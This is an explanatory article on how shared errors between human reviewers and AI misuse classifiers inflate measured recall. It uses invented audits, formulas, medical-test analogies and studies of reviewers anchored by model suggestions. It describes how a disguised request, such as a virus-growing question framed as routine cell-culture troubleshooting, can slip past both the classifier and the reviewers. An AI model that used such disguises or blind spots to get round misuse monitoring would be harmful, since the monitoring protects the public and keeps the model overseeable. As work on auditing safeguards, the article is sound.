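# Correlated errors between human reviewers and AI misuse classifiers

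## How human reviewers are used to check a misuse classifier

A misuse classifier is an automated system that flags requests to an AI model, or answers from it, that would help someone cause harm, such as building a weapon, committing fraud or attacking a computer network. Companies that offer AI models to the public run these classifiers over more text than any staff could read, and they need to know how much harmful material the classifiers miss. To find out, they usually compare the classifier with human reviewers, who read conversations and label each one harmful or harmless. If both miss the same harmful conversation, it is counted as harmless, and the classifier looks better than it is. Statisticians call mistakes that tend to fall on the same items correlated errors.

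### From a conversation to a label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus, and the chatbot answers. The classifier processes the exchange and produces a score that rises with the likelihood of harm. Some classifiers are themselves language models. Anthropic prompts or specially trains versions of its Claude models to detect particular kinds of violation (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a dedicated classifier from the AI company Reflection. This classifier gives every item 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in the company's policy.

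A classifier's miss rate means little without its threshold, the score at which it flags an item. Iris flags an item by default when any of its 14 scores reaches 0.5, but an operator can change this threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful requests but also flags more safe ones. The developers' own test set held 1,479 harmful requests and 1,716 safe ones. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the safe requests, Iris caught 1,162 of the harmful ones (78.6%). With a limit of 10%, it caught 1,310 (88.6%), which meant 148 fewer misses and roughly 86 more false alarms.

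A flagged item may go through several automated steps before a person sees it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage system for one of the company's most capable models. A fast classifier flags content related to biological and chemical risk or cybersecurity. A reasoning model then classifies the response against a list of threats, and the system blocks high-risk responses. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may receive deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review.

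The reviewer who opens the virus conversation works from a harm taxonomy, a written list of harm categories with rules for labelling items. Under the procedure in Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, employees who read flagged content "either confirm or correct the classification" according to predefined guidelines. Their verdict is the label, which can determine what happens to the user's account and also serve as evidence about the classifier.

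### Recall, miss rate, base rate and kappa

In an invented example, 20 out of 1,000 conversations are truly harmful. The classifier flags 15 of the 20, along with 10 harmless ones. Reviewers then read all 1,000 and raise no false alarms, but they recognise only 16 of the 20 harmful conversations.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and reviewers label it harmful | 12 | 4 | 16 |
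| Harmful, but reviewers label it harmless | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless, and reviewers label it harmless | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are truly harmful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. True recall is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The true miss rate is the other 25%. In a real audit, these figures can't be calculated directly because they require the true status of every item. An auditor can instead calculate measured recall, the share of items the reviewers call harmful that the classifier flags. Here that is 12 of 16, also 75%. The two recall figures match because of how the reviewers' mistakes are distributed in this example, but they may not match in a real audit. One conversation in the table is a shared miss, a harmful item that both the classifier and the reviewers judged harmless.

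Auditors often report kappa as well, a measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The classifier and the reviewers gave the same verdict on 983 of the 1,000 conversations: 12 that both called harmful and 971 that both called harmless. Two raters who marked 2.5% and 1.6% of conversations as harmful at random would agree about 96% of the time. Kappa is 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The harmful conversation that both missed is among the 971, so it counts as agreement.

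The gap can be wider in real data. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a language model labelled 60,668 online comments for toxicity and flagged 7.5% of them. Its error rates imply that it agreed with the reference labels on about 90% of the comments, but its kappa against those labels was 0.31. It caught only 36.6% of the toxic comments.

### Test sets and samples of live traffic

The cheaper way to estimate recall is to use a labelled test set. A developer gathers conversations, obtains a label for each, runs the classifier on all of them and counts how many of the harmful ones it flags. Because the developer chooses the contents, the set can include many harmful items, which made up 46% of the requests in the Iris test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card, from July 2025, describes a set that biology experts labelled by hand and cross-calibrated. OpenAI filled it with borderline cases and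 successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) that an earlier version of its monitor had missed. On this set, the monitor's recall was 83.8% and its precision, the share of flagged items that were correctly flagged, was 64.7%.

The share of harmful cases a classifier catches can change a good deal with the contents of the test set. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety tool, which caught 93.6% of the harmful cases written by Claude but 67.9% of those written by another model, Qwen. The tool caught 19 of the 28 Qwen cases, which gives a 95% interval of 49% to 82%.

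The labels in a test set can come from models instead of people. Ovalle and colleagues labelled the responses in the Iris test by majority vote of three language models. They compared a separate panel of models, which had labelled their training data, with the majority view of three human annotators, and the two agreed on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

A test set can also omit cases its makers did not think of. To find those, someone has to look at live traffic, especially the traffic the classifier let through. Much routine review does not cover that traffic. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, for instance, states that human experts review material only when a classifier has flagged it. Such review exposes false alarms but not misses. To find misses, reviewers can read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model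 misuse* states that the company's enforcement team regularly audits its classifiers and queues human reviews for this purpose, but it does not say how the team picks the items.

Harm is rare, so a random sample contains few examples of it. Some published base rates come from a related problem, users in mental distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that at such low rates small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers a lot.

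Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches three quarters of those. Then it misses roughly one conversation in 40,000. Reviewers who read 1,000 unflagged conversations will almost certainly find no misses, and they will learn almost nothing from this, because a classifier that never flagged anything would pass the same check nine times in ten. For a 95% chance of finding even one miss, they would need to read about 120,000 conversations. At a minute each, that is 2,000 hours, or about a working year for one person. Estimating the miss rate to within a fifth either way would take about 100 misses, or about four million conversations.

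A model often does the first reading because there are too many exchanges for people to read. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on about 133 million contractor exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company had a Claude model scan every human turn. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, meaning staged attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the model failed to flag a harmful exchange, staff had little chance of seeing it.

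### What both checks assume

The auditor treats the reviewers' labels as the truth, whether the items come from a test set or from live traffic. This is sound if the reviewers are always right. It can also work if they miss some misuse, as long as their misses are unrelated to the classifier's. This second condition is called conditional independence, which means that among items of the same true status (misuse or benign), the reviewers are equally likely to err whether or not the classifier errs.

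The standard example comes from medicine. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) analysed two tests for an intestinal worm, Strongyloides, in 162 Cambodian refugees to Canada. One test looked for the parasite in stool under a microscope, and the other was a blood test. The stool test was positive for 40 people and the blood test for 125, so at least one of them was often wrong.

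Suppose 100 people are infected, and the stool test detects 30 of them and the blood test 80. (These are round numbers within the ranges that specialists gave Dendukuri and Joseph.) If the tests are conditionally independent, the blood test does equally well on the people the stool test found and the people it missed. It therefore detects 80% of the 70 people the stool test missed, and both tests miss the other 14. But the stool test detects heavy infections more easily, because they put more parasites under the microscope. If the blood test also works better on heavy infections, both tests tend to miss people with light ones, and the number missed by both can rise from 14 to as many as 20.

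Conditional independence requires the two tests to be independent only within the infected group and, separately, within the healthy group. Across the whole population, they will agree more often than chance because both respond to the disease.

In the table of 1,000 conversations, the classifier and the reviewers take the place of the two tests. The reviewers recognised 12 of the 15 harmful conversations that the classifier flagged and 4 of the 5 that it passed, which is 80% in each case. Because they missed the same proportion of both groups, their errors left measured recall at its true value. The classifier and the reviewers both missed one harmful conversation, but some shared misses are expected by chance. Their errors are not independent only if there are more or fewer shared misses than their separate miss rates predict. Like a light infection for the two tests, a disguised request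 may well be harder for both the classifier and the reviewers to detect.

### Noise, disagreement and shared misses

Reviewers make several kinds of errors, and most are not misses they share with the classifier. The simplest kind is noise, as when a tired reviewer skims a long conversation or clicks the wrong button. A colleague, or the same reviewer the next morning, would have labelled the conversation differently. When harm is rare, noise can make the classifier look far worse than it is. If reviewers wrongly mark one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, the sample of 120,000 unflagged conversations yields about 120 false discoveries alongside an expected three real ones. A second reading corrects most of these errors.

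A second reading does not resolve honest disagreement, because two careful people can both understand a conversation and still differ over whether it is harmful. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used a 2023 dataset in which 112 people each rated the same 350 conversations with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. The median rater's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.51 with the group's average, where 1 would be a perfect match. Experts also disagree. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge its model's answers in mental-health conversations, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

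Disagreement among human reviewers also makes it harder to compare them with a machine. Elangovan et al. (2025) found in *Beyond Correlation* that when many items divide the human raters, automated labels can appear to match the human majority about as well as people match one another. On items where the raters are consistent, the automated labels fall well short of human agreement. A company can settle some disagreements by writing a more exact rule into its taxonomy or by adjudication, a further review that decides an item's label, but both remedies depend on a visible conflict between labels.

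No such conflict arises when the classifier and the reviewer both miss a harmful request. Suppose the user who wants to grow the virus words the request as a troubleshooting question about a routine cell culture. The classifier gives it a low score. When it turns up in the random sample, a reviewer with no laboratory training takes it for a student's homework and labels it harmless. The reviewer would immediately call it harmful if shown what the question was for, so the mistake doesn't come from carelessness or a different idea of harm. A second reviewer with the same background would probably make the same mistake, and the classifier and both reviewers would then agree on the wrong verdict.

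## What shared mistakes do to the measured miss rate

A hypothetical audit in which the true answers are known shows how far this kind of agreement can distort the measured miss rate. A chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier flags 800 of the harmful ones. Reviewers read all 1,000,000 conversations and also recognise 800 of the harmful ones, though not necessarily the same 800. Neither ever mistakes a harmless conversation for a harmful one. Reviewing every conversation is unrealistic, but it removes sampling error from the example.

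True recall is therefore 80% and the true miss rate is 20%. Only the overlap between the two sets of 800 is still unspecified. If the errors are independent, the reviewers recognise 80% of the conversations the classifier flagged and 80% of those it missed, so the sets share 640 conversations. If the errors are shared, the overlap is larger. The right-hand column of the table assumes an overlap of 760.

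| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 640 | 760 |
| Only the classifier catches | 160 | 40 |
| Only the reviewers catch | 160 | 40 |
| Neither catches (shared misses) | 40 | 160 |
| True recall | 80% | 80% |
| Measured recall | 640/800 = 80% | 760/800 = 95% |

The auditor can calculate only measured recall, which matches true recall when errors are independent. When errors are shared, the measured miss rate is 5%, a quarter of the true rate, even though the classifier and the reviewers are exactly as accurate as before.

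Measured recall is the classifier's recall on only the conversations that the reviewers recognised. With shared errors, the classifier catches 95% of those 800 but only 20% (40) of the 200 that the reviewers missed, which the auditor's figure leaves out.

### The formula for measured recall

The size of the overlap has a standard measure, the conditional covariance. This is the amount by which the joint detection rate among truly harmful items exceeds the product of the two separate rates. In the audit the product is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. With shared errors the joint rate is 0.76, so the covariance is 0.12. With independent errors it is zero. Dendukuri and Joseph credit the underlying equation to a 1985 paper by Vacek:

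joint detection rate = true recall × reviewer recall + conditional covariance.

The covariance changes every row of the table by 120 conversations. It increases the number that the classifier and the reviewers both catch and the number that they both miss, and it reduces the two rows for conversations that only one of them catches. The classifier's total and the reviewers' total each stay at 800.

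When reviewers raise no false alarms, measured recall is the joint detection rate divided by reviewer recall. Dividing the equation above by reviewer recall gives

measured recall = true recall + conditional covariance / reviewer recall.

With shared errors, the classifier's measured catch rate is 0.80 + 0.12/0.80 = 0.95. Because the covariance is divided by the reviewers' catch rate, the same covariance inflates the measured rate more when reviewers catch less misuse.

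Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the limits of the covariance, which for this audit are −0.04 and 0.16. The upper limit applies when the classifier and the reviewers catch the same 800 conversations. Measured recall is then 100%, and the audit finds no misses even though 200 harmful conversations go undetected. The lower limit applies when the two sets overlap as little as possible. Two sets of 800 drawn from 1,000 must have at least 600 in common, so measured recall can't fall below 600/800, or 75%. Measured recall can therefore be up to 20 points above the classifier's true recall of 80%, or up to five points below it.

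Covariance can be negative when two tests pick up different kinds of case, as Subtil and colleagues note for medical tests. For example, reviewers might recognise a fraud that the classifier misses, while the classifier might detect chemistry that the reviewers don't understand. Most of the medical literature covers only positive covariance, on the grounds that it is biologically more plausible.

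The classifier and the reviewers can share as many misses as the table shows without influencing each other. Suppose 158 of the harmful conversations are too well disguised for either to recognise, and each catches 95% of the other 842, independently. Each then catches 800, they catch 760 in common, and both miss 160. A milder difference between easy and hard conversations has far less effect. If each caught 90% of one half and 70% of the other, again independently, they would catch 650 in common, and measured recall would be 81%.

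*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) used simulations of medical tests to examine statistical models that estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests at once. Ignoring the dependence between tests generally introduced little bias, even when a shared factor had a moderate effect on both tests. The covariance was highest when the factor had only two values and a very strong effect on both tests. In a misuse audit, a disguise that either works completely or doesn't would be a similar factor. The bias in the measured miss rate therefore depends heavily on how much of the harmful material is almost undetectable to both the human reviewers and the classifier.

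### An example from typhoid testing

Doctors who evaluate typhoid tests face the same difficulty. They usually compare a new test with blood culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's blood. A positive culture is reliable, but culture detects only about half of all cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) includes an example in which a new test truly detects 80% of infections. The comparison gives the correct 80% if the new test's errors are independent of the culture's, but 96% if the two results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients.

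The formula gives the same result. Correlation is covariance rescaled to have a maximum of 1. For tests that detect 80% and 50% of cases, a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a covariance of 0.08, and 0.80 + 0.08/0.50 = 0.96. The covariance of 0.12 in the misuse audit corresponds to a much stronger correlation of 0.75. With blood culture, a weaker correlation produces a similar distortion because the culture misses more cases than the reviewers do. If the correlation were 0.4, the measured recall in the misuse audit would be 88%.

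Storey and colleagues also pooled 16 real comparisons between blood culture and tests that detect the bacterium's DNA. By coincidence, the pooled sensitivity (the medical term for recall) was also 96%. The DNA tests may find nearly every infection, or they may find nearly every infection that culture finds and a smaller share of the rest. Storey and colleagues warn that errors in the reference test still bias their pooled figures.

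### Why higher agreement is not reassuring

An auditor worried about label quality may calculate kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. In the invented audit, kappa is 0.80 with independent errors and 0.95 with shared errors. It rises only because the classifier and the reviewers miss more of the same conversations, and these shared misses count as agreements. The number of conversations they disagree on falls from 320 to 80.

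Kappa adds almost no information here. When two raters mark the same share p of items as harmful, the formula for kappa reduces to

kappa = (share that both mark harmful − p²) / (p − p²).

Both the classifier and the reviewers mark 0.08% of conversations, so p² is less than one in a million and barely affects kappa. Kappa is therefore almost equal to measured recall, which is the share of conversations that both mark divided by the share that the reviewers mark. A company that reports a recall of 95% adds almost no information by also reporting a kappa of 0.95.

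Higher agreement also makes the reviewers less useful as a second line of defence. When the company acts on harm recognised by either the classifier or a reviewer, it catches 960 of the 1,000 harmful conversations if the errors are independent, but only 840 if they are shared. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes this effect in tests for infections in pigs and cattle. When two tests tend to detect the same infected animals, acting on a positive result from either one catches fewer infections than independence would predict.

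### False alarms push the figure down

So far the reviewers have never mislabelled a harmless conversation. Real reviewers do, and when harm is rare even a tiny rate of false alarms can overwhelm the effect of shared misses. The general formula that Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco derive takes account of both. With shorter symbols than theirs, it reads

measured recall = [b(CR + covH) + (1 − b)(cr + covS)] / [bR + (1 − b)r].

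Here b is the base rate, C is the classifier's true recall and R is the reviewers' recall. Their false-alarm rates, c and r, are the shares of harmless conversations that each wrongly marks as harmful. The conditional covariance is covH among harmful conversations and covS among harmless ones.

Suppose the reviewers in the audit with shared errors wrongly mark 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, while the classifier still raises no false alarms. The four parts of the formula then correspond to these numbers of conversations:

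| Part | Meaning | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| b(CR + covH) | Harmful, and both mark them | 760 |
| (1 − b)(cr + covS) | Harmless, but both mark them | 0 |
| bR | Harmful, and the reviewers mark them | 800 |
| (1 − b)r | Harmless, but the reviewers mark them | 999 |

Measured recall is 760 / (800 + 999), or about 42%. The auditor sees 1,039 apparent misses, but only 40 are real. With independent errors, measured recall would be 36%. If r is zero, both terms for harmless conversations disappear, the base rate cancels, and the formula reduces to the simpler one above.

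The two biases can also cancel. If the reviewers wrongly marked 150 harmless conversations as misuse, measured recall would be 760/950, or 80%, which matches the true value, but the 160 shared misses would still go undetected. If the reviewers then stopped raising false alarms, measured recall would rise to 95%, further from the true value.

This explains why statisticians have disagreed about the direction of the bias. Valenstein concluded in 1990 that highly correlated errors make a test look better than it is, according to *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022). *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) showed that this is not always true. In its example, the test and the reference each detect 80% of cases and correctly clear 80% of healthy people, and their errors are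 moderately correlated. Comparing the two understates the test's sensitivity when the disease is rare and overstates it when the disease is common. With a covariance of 0.08 among both ill and healthy people, the general formula gives a measured sensitivity of 69% when one person in ten is ill, 80% (the true value) when a third are, and 84% when half are.

The base rate matters in the same way for misuse classifiers, because developers often build test sets with a large share of harmful material, as in the Iris test. Suppose the reviewers from the invented audit label a test set with the same 1,000 harmful conversations but only 1,000 harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they wrongly mark about one harmless conversation as harmful. Measured recall is then 95%, compared with 42% on live traffic. The classifier's true recall is 80% in both cases, but someone who saw both measured figures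 might conclude that it performs much worse on live traffic.

The classifier and the reviewers can also raise the same false alarms. If both mark a novelist's poisoning scene as dangerous, the auditor will count this as a success for the classifier. In the extreme case, the classifier wrongly flags the same 999 harmless conversations as the reviewers, and measured recall rises from 42% to 98%.

Shared false positives can raise measured sensitivity more than shared misses do. In an example from Subtil and colleagues, with values typical of infections such as tuberculosis, one person in ten is infected. The new test detects 90% of infections and gives a false positive for 10% of uninfected people, while the reference test detects 60% and gives a false positive for 5%. By their formula, the new test's measured sensitivity is 56% if the two tests' errors are independent. It rises to 61% if the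 tests share as many misses as possible, and to 100% if they also share as many false positives as possible.

Storey and colleagues found the same opposing effects in their typhoid example. They replaced blood culture with a hypothetical reference test that detected 85% of infections and correctly cleared 85% of uninfected people. The new test's true sensitivity was 80%, but it appeared to be 51% when the two tests' errors were independent, 67% when the correlation was 0.4, and 79% when it was 0.7. The 79% is close to the true value only because two large effects offset each other.

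### Checking the positive labels

Auditors can remove most of the false-alarm bias with fairly little work. In the audit with 999 false labels, the reviewers marked 1,799 conversations as harmful. A more experienced reviewer can reread those in a few days and remove the false labels, without returning to the other 998,201. If this second review is accurate, 800 positive labels remain.

Measured recall then returns to 95%. The earlier figure was far too low, but this one is far too high, because the adjudicator never saw the 160 shared misses, none of which was among the 1,799. The new figure is also less likely to prompt further investigation, since the labels contain no known errors and agreement is high, with kappa recovering from 0.58 with the false labels to 0.95 without them.

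Adjudication is still worth doing because, once false alarms are removed, any gap between measured and true recall must come from the covariance among harmful conversations. An auditor who leaves the false labels in place has two unknown biases of opposite sign and can't tell whether the reported figure is too high or too low.

### When the worse classifier scores higher

Shared misses can also mislead a company about which of two classifiers is better. Suppose a rival classifier catches 850 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, and its errors are independent of the reviewers'. The reviewers recognise 80% of those 850, so the rival and the reviewers both catch 680, and the rival's measured recall is 85%. The original classifier catches 50 fewer harmful conversations but has a measured recall of 95%, because its errors resemble the reviewers'.

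An improvement to the original classifier can be just as hard to see. Suppose its developers retrain it, and it now catches 100 of the 160 shared misses along with everything it caught before. True recall rises from 80% to 90%, but measured recall stays at 95% because the reviewers still label those 100 conversations harmless. The new detections also look like false alarms, so measured precision falls from 95% (760 of 800 flags confirmed) to 84% (760 of 900). A team that relied on these two measured figures would probably reject the better version.

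Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe a similar risk among human experts. Three radiologists independently read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. A statistical model that assumed independent errors estimated that one radiologist missed 36% of cases and the other two missed 24% and 25%. The first radiologist may have been less accurate, but the data were also consistent with the other two making correlated errors, in which case their agreement would have made the first look worse.

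Walter and Irwig also report Vacek's 1985 finding that, when two tests are used in two populations and the tests' errors are positively correlated, a method that assumes independence generally underestimates the error rates. The method can either overestimate or underestimate the prevalence of the disease.

### Dividing by the wrong recall

An auditor who knows that reviewers miss harmful conversations may try to correct for it. Suppose the company has tested its reviewers on conversations of known status and found that they recognise 80% of the harmful ones. In the audit with shared errors, the reviewers find 40 conversations that the classifier missed. Assuming these are 80% of all the classifier's misses, the auditor estimates a total of 40/0.8 = 50, but the true total is 200.

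The corrected estimate of recall is 800/850, or 94%, just below the uncorrected 95%. The auditor has allowed for imperfect reviewers and may think the problem is solved.

The correction fails because 80% is the reviewers' average recall over all harmful conversations. They recognise 760 of the 800 that the classifier flagged (95%), but only 40 of the 200 that it missed (20%). To estimate the total number of misses, the auditor needs to divide the 40 that reviewers found by their recall on missed conversations, and 40/0.2 gives the correct 200. If the errors were independent, both rates would be 80% and the correction would work, because reviewers would find 160 misses and 160/0.8 is also 200.

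The covariance determines the gap between the two divisors:

reviewer recall on missed items = average reviewer recall − conditional covariance / true miss rate.

In the audit, the reviewers' recall on the classifier's misses is 0.80 − 0.12/0.20 = 0.20. The covariance is divided by the true miss rate, so a small covariance can have a large effect when the classifier misses few harmful conversations. If a classifier caught 95% of harmful conversations and the reviewers still caught 80%, a covariance of 0.03 would reduce their recall on its misses from 80% to 20%.

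More elaborate corrections can fail for the same reason. If errors are independent and the reference test's accuracy is known exactly, statisticians can calculate the new test's true accuracy. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several such methods on simulated data with dependent errors. In one scenario, the new test had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the reference had 90% for both, and the covariance between the two tests was 0.05 among both the ill and the healthy. All the methods performed poorly in the scenarios with dependent errors, since they were designed for independent ones.

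### When reviewers find no misses

The choice of divisor matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose the company's reviewers read a random sample of 50,000 from the 999,200 conversations that the classifier did not flag, instead of reading all million conversations. After adjudication, they find no harmful ones.

This result puts an upper limit on q, the share of unflagged conversations that are misses the reviewers would recognise. The chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq) when q is small. This chance falls to 5% when nq is about 3, so q is at most 3/n with 95% confidence, a limit known as the rule of three. For a sample of 50,000 conversations, the limit is 0.006%, or about 60 conversations in the unflagged traffic.

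The company might use the rule of three to report that its classifier missed at most 60 harmful conversations, but that bound covers only the misses that reviewers would have recognised. To bound all misses, the auditor must divide 60 by the reviewers' recall on the items the classifier missed. The table shows how the result changes with that recall. The last column assumes, as before, that the classifier correctly flagged 800 harmful conversations.

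| Reviewer recall on missed items | Upper limit on misses | Lower limit on true recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 93% |
| 80% | 75 | 91% |
| 20% | 300 | 73% |
| 5% | 1,200 | 40% |

In the invented audit, the true number of misses is 200 and the true recall is 80%. The limits in the top two rows exclude these values, but the limit of 300, calculated with the correct divisor, does not exclude them.

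Shared errors also make an audit more likely to find no misses. A sample of 50,000 would contain about ten of the 200 misses. With shared errors, the reviewers would recognise two of those ten on average, and about one audit in seven would find none. With independent errors, they would recognise eight on average, and only about one audit in 3,000 would find none.

Reading more conversations helps, but the number needed rises as the reviewers' recall on the classifier's misses falls. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier missed no more than 60 harmful conversations, reviewers with a recall of 20% would have to read about 250,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful. At a minute each, that is roughly two years of work for one person. The calculation also requires knowing the reviewers' recall, which we know here only because the audit is invented. A real auditor can test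 reviewers on harmful conversations the classifier caught, but has no list of the ones it missed.

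## Reviewers who see a model's answer before giving their own

How often reviewers recognise what a classifier missed depends partly on what they see on screen. Some reviewers have model assistance, which means they see a model's label, score, highlight or explanation while they label. Reviewers at Microsoft, for instance, confirm or correct a classification that software has already made. If the assisting model is the classifier under test, its mistakes can end up in the labels that the auditor uses to find those mistakes.

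### What the reviewer sees

In the earlier example, a user disguises a question about growing a virus as trouble with a routine cell culture. The classifier scores the conversation 0.04, far below its threshold.

A pre-filled label makes agreement easiest. If the form opens with "harmless" already selected, a reviewer who agrees can move on to the next item, while one who disagrees has to change the selection and perhaps write a reason. A text suggestion, such as "Suggested label: harmless", influences the reviewer less because they still have to choose a label.

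Even without a verdict, a score can influence reviewers. A reviewer who knows that the classifier flags conversations at 0.5 will expect to find little misuse in one that scores 0.04. Highlighting the sentences that raised the score also steers attention, and a low-scoring conversation will have no highlights. The highlights can also be in the wrong place. If the software highlights an insult near the start, a reviewer who has dealt with it may skim a later question about cell culture.

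A written rationale is most persuasive when the reviewer knows little about the subject. For example, "The user is troubleshooting a standard laboratory procedure" sounds reasonable, and a reviewer without laboratory training has no grounds to reject it.

Researchers have built several of these forms for harmful content. In a preregistered experiment in *ComplLLM* (2026), people judged whether conversations were toxic. Depending on the condition, they saw no AI help, only a "toxic" or "not toxic" label, or a description of features such as explicit insults. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a system that alters hateful text before moderators read it, to protect their mental health. This can also affect the label, since moderators no longer judge the original wording.

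### Accepting an answer and failing to look

Seeing the model's answer first can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong flag, such as one on the novelist's poisoning scene. A second reading of the items labelled harmful can correct such mistakes.

A reviewer can also miss a problem because nothing on the screen suggests looking closely. Nobody has flagged the cell-culture conversation, so the reviewer reads it quickly and passes it. The classifier and the reviewer have then made the same error, and a second reading of the items marked harmful does not catch it. A pre-filled "harmless" label leads to the same error, although in that case the reviewer accepts an explicit answer.

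Experiments need to measure these errors separately, because counting how often people accept suggestions can entirely leave out what they overlook when there is no suggestion.

### Grading GPT-4 by labels it had influenced

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured acceptance and its effect on a model's reported performance. In their preregistered experiment, 410 annotators from Prolific, a platform for paid online tasks, made over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. For each quote, annotators selected all that applied from 20 themes, such as mistrust of the vaccine or the influence of family and friends.

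OpenAI's model GPT-4 had already labelled the same quotes. A control group saw none of its labels. A second group saw them in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI". For the last group, the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's choices on the form. Five people in each group annotated each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of the five chose it.

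| Annotators who had to agree | Share of GPT-4's labels they also gave, without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover all three formats, so telling people that the suggestions came from an AI can't have made much difference under the usual three-of-five majority rule.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the human labels, much as a company might score a classifier. They used F1, which combines precision and recall:

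F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 only when a model finds every relevant item and raises no false alarms, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 themes was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4 had labelled each quote only once, so only the human labels differed between the two comparisons. The F1 of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79, when measured against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions.

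Some individual results changed much more. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for the theme of trust in community organisations. The control group found four quotes in which people based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators with text suggestions found 19. Anyone using the labels made with suggestions would have drawn a different conclusion about what motivated the speakers.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though the assisted groups also had to rate how useful the suggestions were. The assisted groups reported more confidence in their answers. All the groups did about equally well on simple questions that tested whether they understood the task, so such questions would not have revealed how much the labels had shifted.

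The size of the effect may not carry over to misuse review. The annotators were crowdworkers, the themes were open to interpretation, and none of the material concerned AI misuse. Experts with a precise taxonomy might be less swayed by a model's suggestions. The experiment also had no independent ground truth, so part of the rise in F1 could reflect better labels. The overlap figures in the table count only the themes that GPT-4 suggested, so they show strong acceptance of those themes but not whether annotators overlooked others that GPT-4 had left out.

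### Which wrong answers survive a check

A task with known answers shows more clearly which errors people let through. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the written rules to recognise.

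Applying a harm taxonomy is closer to that last kind of work, which makes the 31% worrying. However, every participant saw suggestions, and the rules may have been hard, so we can't tell how many of these errors people would have made without the suggestions.

Beck and colleagues also found that participants made fewer corrections when they had to enter the right value for each suggestion they rejected. Companies that ask reviewers to justify disagreement but not agreement may therefore discourage them from correcting errors. People with favourable attitudes to AI overlooked more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Participants were no more careful with later suggestions when the first three were all wrong than when they were all right.

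### Why assisted reviewers agree with each other

Suppose two reviewers face a borderline conversation and each is equally likely to call it harmful or harmless. Working separately, they agree half the time. Now suppose both first see the same suggested label from a model, and each adopts it 80% of the time and otherwise decides as before. Each then gives the suggested label 90% of the time, and the two agree 82% of the time, whether or not the suggestion is correct.

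Companies often check label quality by having two people label the same items and treating high agreement as a sign of reliable labels. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when annotators have all seen the same machine-made labels. They cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic with such assistance than without it. Schroeder and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators also gave rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance.

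A second reading loses much of its value if the second reader sees the same score as the first. Using a model as the second reader doesn't avoid the problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that showing language models an earlier wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

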